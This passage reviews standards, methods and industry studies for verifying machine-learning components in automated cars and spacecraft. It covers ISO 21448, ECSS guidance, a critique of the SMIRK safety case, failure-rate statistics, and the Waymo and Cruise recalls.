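A learned component fits this scheme badly. When a network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, no part of the car is broken and the code has no mistake that a check could reveal. Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from data on the parts, but they have no such data for missed pedestrians.

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They test the known conditions and change the function if the risk is too high. They then search for unknown conditions and estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous one. That estimate is especially hard for a neural network that processes camera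 images, because nobody can list every scene the camera might record.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data, testing, monitoring in use and the safety argument. It fits learned components much better than they do, but it sets no acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector, so developers have to justify their own. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

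ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision. It requires manufacturers to pass driving tests and an audit of their safety documentation. UN negotiators planned a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would also require a safety case.

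### The European handbook for space

The *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) is the main European guide to machine learning on spacecraft. Its publisher, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), brings together ESA, national space agencies and industry. The handbook is guidance, so a project can depart from it without breaking a requirement. ECSS wrote it because its binding software standards are designed for deterministic, hand-written programs.

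ECSS grades software from A to D by the harm a failure could cause. The handbook does not cover category A. That category includes software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing people, when nothing else would prevent the harm. A learned component with such a function can move down to category B if it has a suitable backup. The backup can be hardware, an operating procedure or other software, but backup software must meet the requirements for category A.

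In one of the handbook's examples, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft during an approach. A Kalman filter, a conventional method that combines measurements with a model of motion, calculates the range of plausible distances. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can ignore the network or move away.

ECSS advises developers to compare their datasets with the conditions the mission will face, including the worst cases. It also advises them to use the test set only once, at the end, and to keep artificially altered copies of images out of it. ECSS suggests using 10% of the data for testing when there are fewer than 10,000 samples, though 1% may be enough when there are more than a million.

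ECSS also offers a rule of thumb for the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A score above 0.9 is very good and one below 0.8 is a reason to discard the model, although the right limit depends on the application. For example, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall scores 0.9 but misses one object in ten, which could be far too many for a docking camera.

The handbook's model tests include noisy and unfamiliar inputs, adversarial images, formal proofs and statistical sampling. They also include neuron coverage as a proxy for the quality of a test set, although Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a weak link between coverage and faults. ECSS recommends repeating the tests after engineers shrink a network to fit the on-board computer, because shrinking can change its outputs.

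Satellites need a test that cars rarely do, because a radiation particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Testers can imitate this by flipping bits in the network's weights. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

When analysing the whole system, ECSS treats the network as a black box. Engineers list the ways it could fail, such as giving no answer, a wrong answer or a late one, and trace the effect of each on the spacecraft. For example, a network that fires a lunar lander's engine too early wastes fuel, while one that fires it too late may cause a crash. For serious failures, ECSS recommends a safety cage of conventional components and advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". After launch, operators should watch for changes in the data and be able to upload new weights.

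ESA's project with KP Labs and Airbus, which includes the work on telemetry monitoring, is meant to help extend the handbook and create an industry-wide standard. It will produce a plan for verifying learned components and a software framework for carrying it out.

*Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) describes Aerosafe, a method from the European satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. Aerosafe extends AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components. AMLAS does not fully match the reviews that ECSS requires, so Aerosafe places its steps within those reviews. Category C software needs basic testing and documentation. Category B software also needs checks of the dataset and an independent assessment of the model.

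Aerosafe also covers category A, for which Petrucci lists formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. Formal verification may be hard for neural networks that process camera images, since the largest controllers in the 2026 verification competition had no more than 1,000 neurons. Petrucci acknowledges that formal verification takes a lot of resources, and that rare situations and changing data remain problems.

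### SMIRK, from claim to evidence

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its design follows a pedestrian detection system that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested earlier.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a safety cage uses an autoencoder to check whether the image resembles the training data, and also checks whether the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

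Borg and colleagues kept the permitted conditions simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS called for 34 pieces of evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. **The system's safety requirement.** SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. **The learned component's requirements.** It recognises pedestrians in all valid scenarios and rejects objects unlike its training data.
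3. **Numerical limits.** These cover misses, false detections, position errors and speed.
4. **Data.** The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and kept the others for testing.
5. **Independent model tests.** Engineers from another company tested the network on 208,884 images containing three figures it had never seen: a woman, a child and a male road worker.
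6. **System tests.** The complete system ran in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then in versions with small random changes.

The limits reflect the hazard analysis. A driver may still be able to brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing if the car suddenly brakes for no reason. Borg and colleagues therefore set a much stricter limit on false detections than on misses. The table shows the independent model tests:

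| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, within the 50 cm limit. In the system tests, SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met all the requirements.

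### The weakest links in SMIRK's argument

That conclusion does not hold for the last row of the table. Under the written requirement, SMIRK must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image in at least 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The testers used a limit of 3%, so the result of 2.3% passed even though it does not meet the requirement.

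The autoencoder caused most of these misses. The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the autoencoder to meet that limit. Within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, all within 50 m. According to the published counts, 2,546 of these correct detections, or 92%, were of the road worker. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may have looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder.

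Each human figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, so roughly a third of the close-range images should show the road worker. If so, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the images that show him, which is above the limit of 7%, even though its overall miss rate was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues did a separate check for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found that SMIRK met the limits for them.

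The effect could be worse in a moving car, because once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly. SMIRK braked in all four system tests with the road worker, but four tests could easily miss such a problem. The autoencoder is itself a learned component, and ECSS's advice against mitigating machine learning with more machine learning is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

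SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians who were only partly in view at the edge of the image, where people stepping into the road from the side first appear.

Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision but count as passes, because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts to brake. In one, the car was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards it. Borg and colleagues report that braking barely reduced the car's speed. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the start and the pedestrian had run at 3 m/s, the car would have slowed to about 12 km/h by the time of impact. The simulated brakes may have responded slowly, or the radar may have reported the pedestrian late.

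There is also little evidence that SMIRK avoids needless braking. It should not brake for objects such as animals and traffic cones, but the tests used only simple shapes. Borg and colleagues name these negative examples as a particular limitation of simulated data.

The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guide, and Borg and colleagues adapted other limits from earlier research. None of these limits is based on an acceptable rate of injuries. Borg and colleagues checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK, but a complete argument would also have to show that a car with this many misses is safe enough, and test results cannot replace that step.

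### How many scenarios a failure rate needs

The formula applied to InnoCube's turns gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n successful tests. When n is large, it is close to a much simpler one:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that fewer than one scenario in a million ends in failure, a team must run about three million scenarios without a failure. At five minutes each, that takes about 29 years on one computer or 10 days on 1,000. If one scenario fails, the team must run about 4.7 million in total.

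A failure rate per scenario also has to be converted to a rate per hour. If a car meets a dangerous pedestrian encounter once every 100 hours, one failure in a million encounters is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That matches the figure for level D, but the encounter rate is only an example, and the actual rate would have to come from traffic data.

As with InnoCube's turns, the bound holds only if the scenarios are representative and the simulator gives the same results as the real world. If 1% of real encounters happen in snow and the simulator has no snow, a car could succeed in all three million runs and still fail in every real encounter in snow. Its true failure rate would then be 1%, or 10,000 times the calculated bound.

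SMIRK's 25 successful system tests would give an upper bound of 11% on its failure rate if they were a random sample. But the testers chose them to cover every pair of settings, such as a running pedestrian with a fast car, so the bound does not strictly apply. The 208,884 test images add little, because many are nearly identical views of the same scenarios and they show only three people.

### What scenarios found by search can support

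The formula requires scenarios to be representative and independent. Scenarios from a search are neither, because the search favours likely failures and uses earlier results to choose later scenarios.

The formula can mislead even when a search finds no failures. Suppose early results lead a search to straight roads, and it runs 1,000 scenarios there without a crash. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula gives a bound of 0.3%, even though none of the scenarios included a curve.

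A single valid failure still disproves a claim that the system is safe in all permitted conditions. Under ISO 21448, it can also reveal a triggering condition, which developers can remove by changing the system or restricting its use. They can then keep the scenario as a permanent test for later versions. Borg and colleagues used systematic combinations of settings to produce SMIRK's evidence, and suggested using search afterwards to find weaknesses.

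Search can also help estimate a failure rate if random sampling follows it. Suppose a search shows that fast cars on curves are dangerous, and traffic data show that they make up 0.1% of encounters. The team fixes the boundaries of this group and draws a fresh random sample from it, in which 40% of scenarios fail. The group therefore adds about 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If 3,000 random scenarios from outside the group all pass, scenarios outside the group add at most 0.1 percentage points. The overall failure rate is then at most about 0.14%, plus an allowance for sampling error in the dangerous group.

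ECSS mentions a more efficient method, subset simulation, which moves towards failures in steps while keeping track of their probability. Suppose 10% of random encounters bring the car within 5 m of a pedestrian. The method generates more of these encounters, in the proportions in which they occur in traffic, and 10% of them come within 3 m. After six such steps, it reaches events with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per step, that takes about 6,000 runs instead of three million.

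The estimate can be badly wrong if some failures give no warning. A car that suddenly loses its camera image at a certain sun angle may have kept a safe distance in every similar scenario, so the method's steps would move away from that failure.

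## What industrial projects report about verification gaps

The standards leave developers to justify how much testing is enough, and engineers at car companies report having no settled way to do so. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker to find out which testing problems matter most to them and whether published research helps. The paper does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars.

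### The questions one carmaker put first

Four practitioners wrote 12 questions about testing automated driving. Five people, including only one of the four, then rated the questions on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

| Question, in short | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the system's architecture, end-to-end or modular, affect the way to test it? | 4.4 |
| How can a team argue that it has tested an end-to-end system completely? | 4.4 |
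| How can a team show that a simulation is credible? | 4.2 |
| How must methods such as unit testing change for end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
| How can a team reuse safety evidence after retraining and software updates? | 3.8 |
| How can a team test the quality of its data? | 3.6 |
| Six questions about completeness and coverage in general | 2.8 to 3.4 |

End-to-end driving worries these engineers because it removes intermediate results they used to check. In a modular car, a tester can compare the detector's list of pedestrians with ground truth before the planner uses it, but an end-to-end network may never produce such a list.

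With only five raters, the order of the top questions is fragile. A mean of 4.4 is 22 points out of 25 and a mean of 4.2 is 21, so one point from one rater separated simulation credibility from the two questions the researchers later studied.

For those two questions, they searched 1,389 papers and kept 17. Sixteen concern architecture, and all of them generate dangerous scenarios. That is useful, but it doesn't show how an engineer should change the whole test strategy. Only one paper addresses completeness. Its method, SAFR-AV, finds real recordings of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns how their speeds and distances vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found it highly relevant, but it doesn't specify how much coverage to aim for. The search excluded papers that did not explicitly target end-to-end systems, so the count understates general research on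 completeness.

### Which research the engineers judged usable

In a workshop, the practitioners saw a summary of each paper. They did not try the papers' tools, and the review does not report how many people contributed to each verdict. A favourable verdict therefore means the idea looked promising to people who know the company's tools.

They considered CCTest highly valuable. It uses a vehicle's braking and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situations the vehicle could still handle. The car in the earlier example needs 12.1 m to stop from 50 km/h, so an obstacle 13 m ahead makes a hard test that a good system can pass. The tests therefore exclude crashes that no system could prevent.

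A method that prints misleading patterns on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt was also highly relevant to them. The company's perception system had partly or entirely missed pedestrians because of the colour of their clothes, for example when the clothes blended into the background. The safety cage in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had similar trouble with a road worker's clothes.

Other methods met with doubts:

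- MORLOT, from Briand's group, changes a scenario while it runs. The practitioners found its scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic.
- UniAda changes pixels across a whole video. They doubted that a real camera would ever record such changes.
- SafeMVDrive generates videos of dangerous traffic from several camera angles. They thought it promising, but its many stages would be difficult to fit into their tools.
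- STCLocker looks for automated cars that block one another. They gave this a lower priority than collisions.

Some obstacles came from the company rather than the research. AutoFuzz needs scenarios that it can change freely, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which the company's tools cannot yet modify. If a tester makes the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind should react, but the recording contains only what that driver did at the time.

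### How companies choose test scenarios

An earlier study also found that companies relied mainly on recordings and expert judgement. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden between May and November 2022. Four companies made vehicles and three provided IT services. Test teams still chose most scenarios by hand.

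One carmaker tested emergency braking more systematically. It recorded hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, defined a hazardous event such as full braking for no reason, and searched the recordings for everything that triggered it. Engineers then turned those moments into tests. Unlike a search in simulation, this method gives a rough idea of how often each trigger occurs. But interviewees warned that a company may have to collect its data again when it changes its sensors.

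Companies can also run a new version of the software in "shadow" mode, in which it receives the car's sensor data and computes commands that the car ignores. Engineers look for moments when its decisions differ from those of the software in control. This tests the new software on real roads without endangering anyone, but it is still offline testing. The shadow software's steering errors never move the car, so they cannot build up as they did in the online tests of the Udacity networks.

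Very few interviewees used search-based testing, although all were interested in it. They gave several reasons for not using it. Searches usually leave out the properties of the real sensors, so they tend to find weaknesses in planning rather than perception. They can also produce many failures that nobody knows how to interpret, or scenarios that would almost never occur. Three interviewees suggested including the probability of a scenario in the search. Others were less worried about realism, because a scenario that looks far-fetched today may become common, as happened with scooters.

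The researchers first interviewed people they knew, then asked them for further contacts. To avoid confidentiality problems, they asked for general views rather than details of each company's work. The interviews can therefore show why a company might avoid a method, but not how common each practice is.

### Labels that annotators disagree on

Recorded drives are of little use for testing perception until someone labels them, and companies struggle to specify what the labels should be. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They then asked 25 workshop participants, five of whom had also been interviewed, to vote on the problems found in the interviews.

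Consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, five of 31 (16%), but several others received four, so the exact order means little. Nobody voted for pixel precision, which is more informative. One interviewee explained that a border two pixels out of place mattered less than hundreds of annotators interpreting the specification differently and giving the same type of object different classes.

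Habibullah (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, appears to analyse the same interviews, so the two papers should count as one sample.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same problem, based on interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants described guidelines that changed mid-project and did not specify whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The instruction to mark only the visible part of an object was also unclear.

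If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, one annotator may draw a box around the visible half and another around the whole body. The intersection over union of these two boxes is 0.5, so a detector that matches one annotator's box perfectly scores 0.5 against the other's.

Some teams measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

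κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 figures, and each marks 95 as pedestrians and five as something else. They agree on 94 of the 100, but chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. They agree on just two of the eight figures that at least one of them marked as something else. Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are right, because both annotators may follow the same bad instruction. If the guidelines leave out construction workers, a network that ignores construction workers will get full marks on a test set labelled the same way.

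Tight budgets make this worse. Interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that halving manual review had let misclassifications through. One said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly at the start.

### Whose experience these studies record

The four groups of practitioners are not fully independent samples. Song is the first author of the 2023 interview study and the 2026 review, and Nouri of Volvo Cars co-authored the 2026 review and the 2025 annotation study. Two other researchers worked on both annotation studies. Most of the evidence comes from a small network around the Swedish car industry, and some people may have taken part more than once. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four independent surveys would be.

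A wider group is hard to reach. Nguyen and Devroey (2025), in *Preliminary Survey on CPS Testing in Various Domains of the Industry*, sent a 53-question survey about cyber-physical systems to companies in several industries. After five months they had nine usable responses, three of them from transport companies. People they met at trade events were enthusiastic, but the researchers never got approval from the companies' legal departments.

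All three transport companies tested complete systems, but not all also tested individual parts or combinations of parts. Some respondents could not say which standards applied to them. Nguyen and Devroey warn against generalising from so few answers, and their questions were not specifically about learned components.

### Briand's criticism of research priorities

In talks in 2021 and 2022, Briand criticised testing research for focusing on single models, assuming access to network internals that suppliers do not share, and neglecting integration, control and risk analysis. This criticism still fits some topics better than others.

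Driving research now puts less emphasis on testing single models. Of the 16 papers in the 2026 review that generate scenarios, 13 change the traffic or the behaviour of other road users instead of altering single images. The review looked only for tests of end-to-end driving, so it cannot show what share of all research such tests make up. But SimFusion, EVITA and the experiments with a small model car also tested complete driving systems in 2025 and 2026. In space vision, ORBIT (2025) still tested one network on separate images.

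An interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues said that a carmaker normally sees a supplier's development details only in on-site joint reviews, because the supplier treats them as intellectual property. Another reported receiving requirements that no supplier can meet, such as never missing a pedestrian. Some carmakers now choose suppliers that will work with them as partners, even if those suppliers are not the cheapest. Where such a partnership fails, the carmaker needs black-box methods. Changing simulated traffic in principle needs no access to a network's weights, but UniAda does.

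Research on learned control has grown most clearly. InnoCube and Astrobee flew learned controllers in 2025, and two new methods for testing such controllers, including DreamTest, appeared in 2026. This work covers only a few controllers, and the flights were short.

Briand's criticism holds best for risk analysis. Only one of the 17 papers in the 2026 review tries to estimate how likely a failure is. It uses subset simulation. The practitioners said their company already used similar techniques, though these work poorly when a scenario has many variables. Even a good estimate of failure probability is only part of a risk analysis, which must also cover how badly people could be hurt.

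### Two faults that reached the road

Two recalls of driverless taxis in the United States show why testing models individually is not enough. Waymo filed one of them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in February 2024, covering 444 vehicles. In December 2023, two of its cars had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. According to Waymo, its software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

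A detector could have found the pickup in every image and passed an offline test. A test could expose the fault only if it checked prediction over time, preferably in a closed loop, and included a vehicle that does not move in the direction it faces. No search algorithm can find this fault if the scenario generator always points simulated vehicles in their direction of travel.

Cruise filed the other recall in November 2023, covering 950 vehicles. The month before, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it normally responded to side impacts by pulling out of traffic.

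This fault lay between the classification of the crash and the choice of a safe response. A system test could have found it only if the simulation continued after the impact, with the pedestrian still in front of or under the car, and the test required the car to stay in place. A search that ends each run at the collision and scores the impact speed would have missed it.

These tests are easier to describe after a crash than to think of beforehand. The recalls also don't show how many other faults the companies found before release. But each fault involved several parts of the car and a sequence of events, so a larger set of labelled images would not have fixed it.

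### Differences between cars and satellites

There is less testimony from satellite makers. Casasco, who heads an ESA section for guidance, navigation and control, calls verifying machine learning a hard problem and expects breakthroughs to come first in cars and civil aviation, with space following. This is one official's summary of what ESA has learned from its projects, not a survey. The two sectors differ in ways that affect how easily methods can transfer:

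| | Cars | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Large fleets can record real drives, but labels are expensive | Few labelled real images exist |
| Access to the operating environment | Test tracks and public roads | Ground facilities, then experiments in orbit |
| Simulators | Many, with imperfect sensors and road users | Several, but some cannot supply the image labels that testers need |
| Repair after release | Software updates and workshop visits | Software updates by radio, but hardly ever hardware repairs |
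| Main consequence of failure | Injury or death | Loss of the mission, or a collision with another spacecraft |

Having little data can be less serious for a satellite than for a car, because a docking network may need to recognise only one spacecraft, whose shape engineers know in advance. Casasco describes an ESA project, completed in 2025, that trained such a system on synthetic images. The system estimated a satellite's position to within a metre and its orientation to within 1.5 degrees, with valid results in over 99% of standard scenarios. Tests on real images are still necessary.

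Casasco recommends experiments in orbit more strongly for machine learning than for other technologies. Such experiments can be relatively safe if engineers choose the satellite well. InnoCube could tumble without harm after a failed manoeuvre, but a car on a busy motorway has no similarly harmless way to fail. Developers of spacecraft that approach other objects cannot take the same risk either.

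Both sectors can repair software quickly. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished in about a month. The team whose satellite tracked the Moon corrected its settings between attempts in January 2026. Fast repairs create a verification problem, however, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. A carmaker that wanted to show a failure rate below one in a million scenarios would have to repeat its three million successful runs for every release, which is why the carmaker's engineers want to reuse safety evidence. A car company can spread the cost of retesting over many vehicles, but a satellite maker may have to pay it for a single spacecraft.

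### Replication and adoption

Most performance figures for these testing methods come from the methods' developers, who choose which systems to test, what time limits to set and how to count failures. Any of these choices can favour their own method.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reports one of the few replications, which applied the decision-tree search from the IEE braking study to automated parking. The search again found more distinct critical scenarios, but its lead in Pareto-front quality did not last. The annual competition for verification programs also allows comparisons on shared problems, though the developers prepare their own programs for it.

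Evidence of lasting use in industry is stronger for general techniques than for particular research tools. The carmaker in the 2026 review already used techniques like subset simulation. Two interviewees in another study used search in exploratory testing, and two others altered images to test their perception networks. Song, Engström and Runeson cite reports from Siemens and Opel about tools for finding critical scenarios, but note that these reports mostly demonstrate the tools rather than describe how companies use them. The braking study does not report that IEE's engineers kept using its decision trees.

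The practitioners in the 2026 review asked for a common framework to compare methods. To be useful to them, it would have to run each method on the same driving system for the same length of time, and count distinct causes of failure instead of crashes. It should also record how many scenarios are plausible according to experienced test engineers. The MORLOT paper reported how well the method found violations, but the practitioners doubted whether its scenarios could happen on a road.
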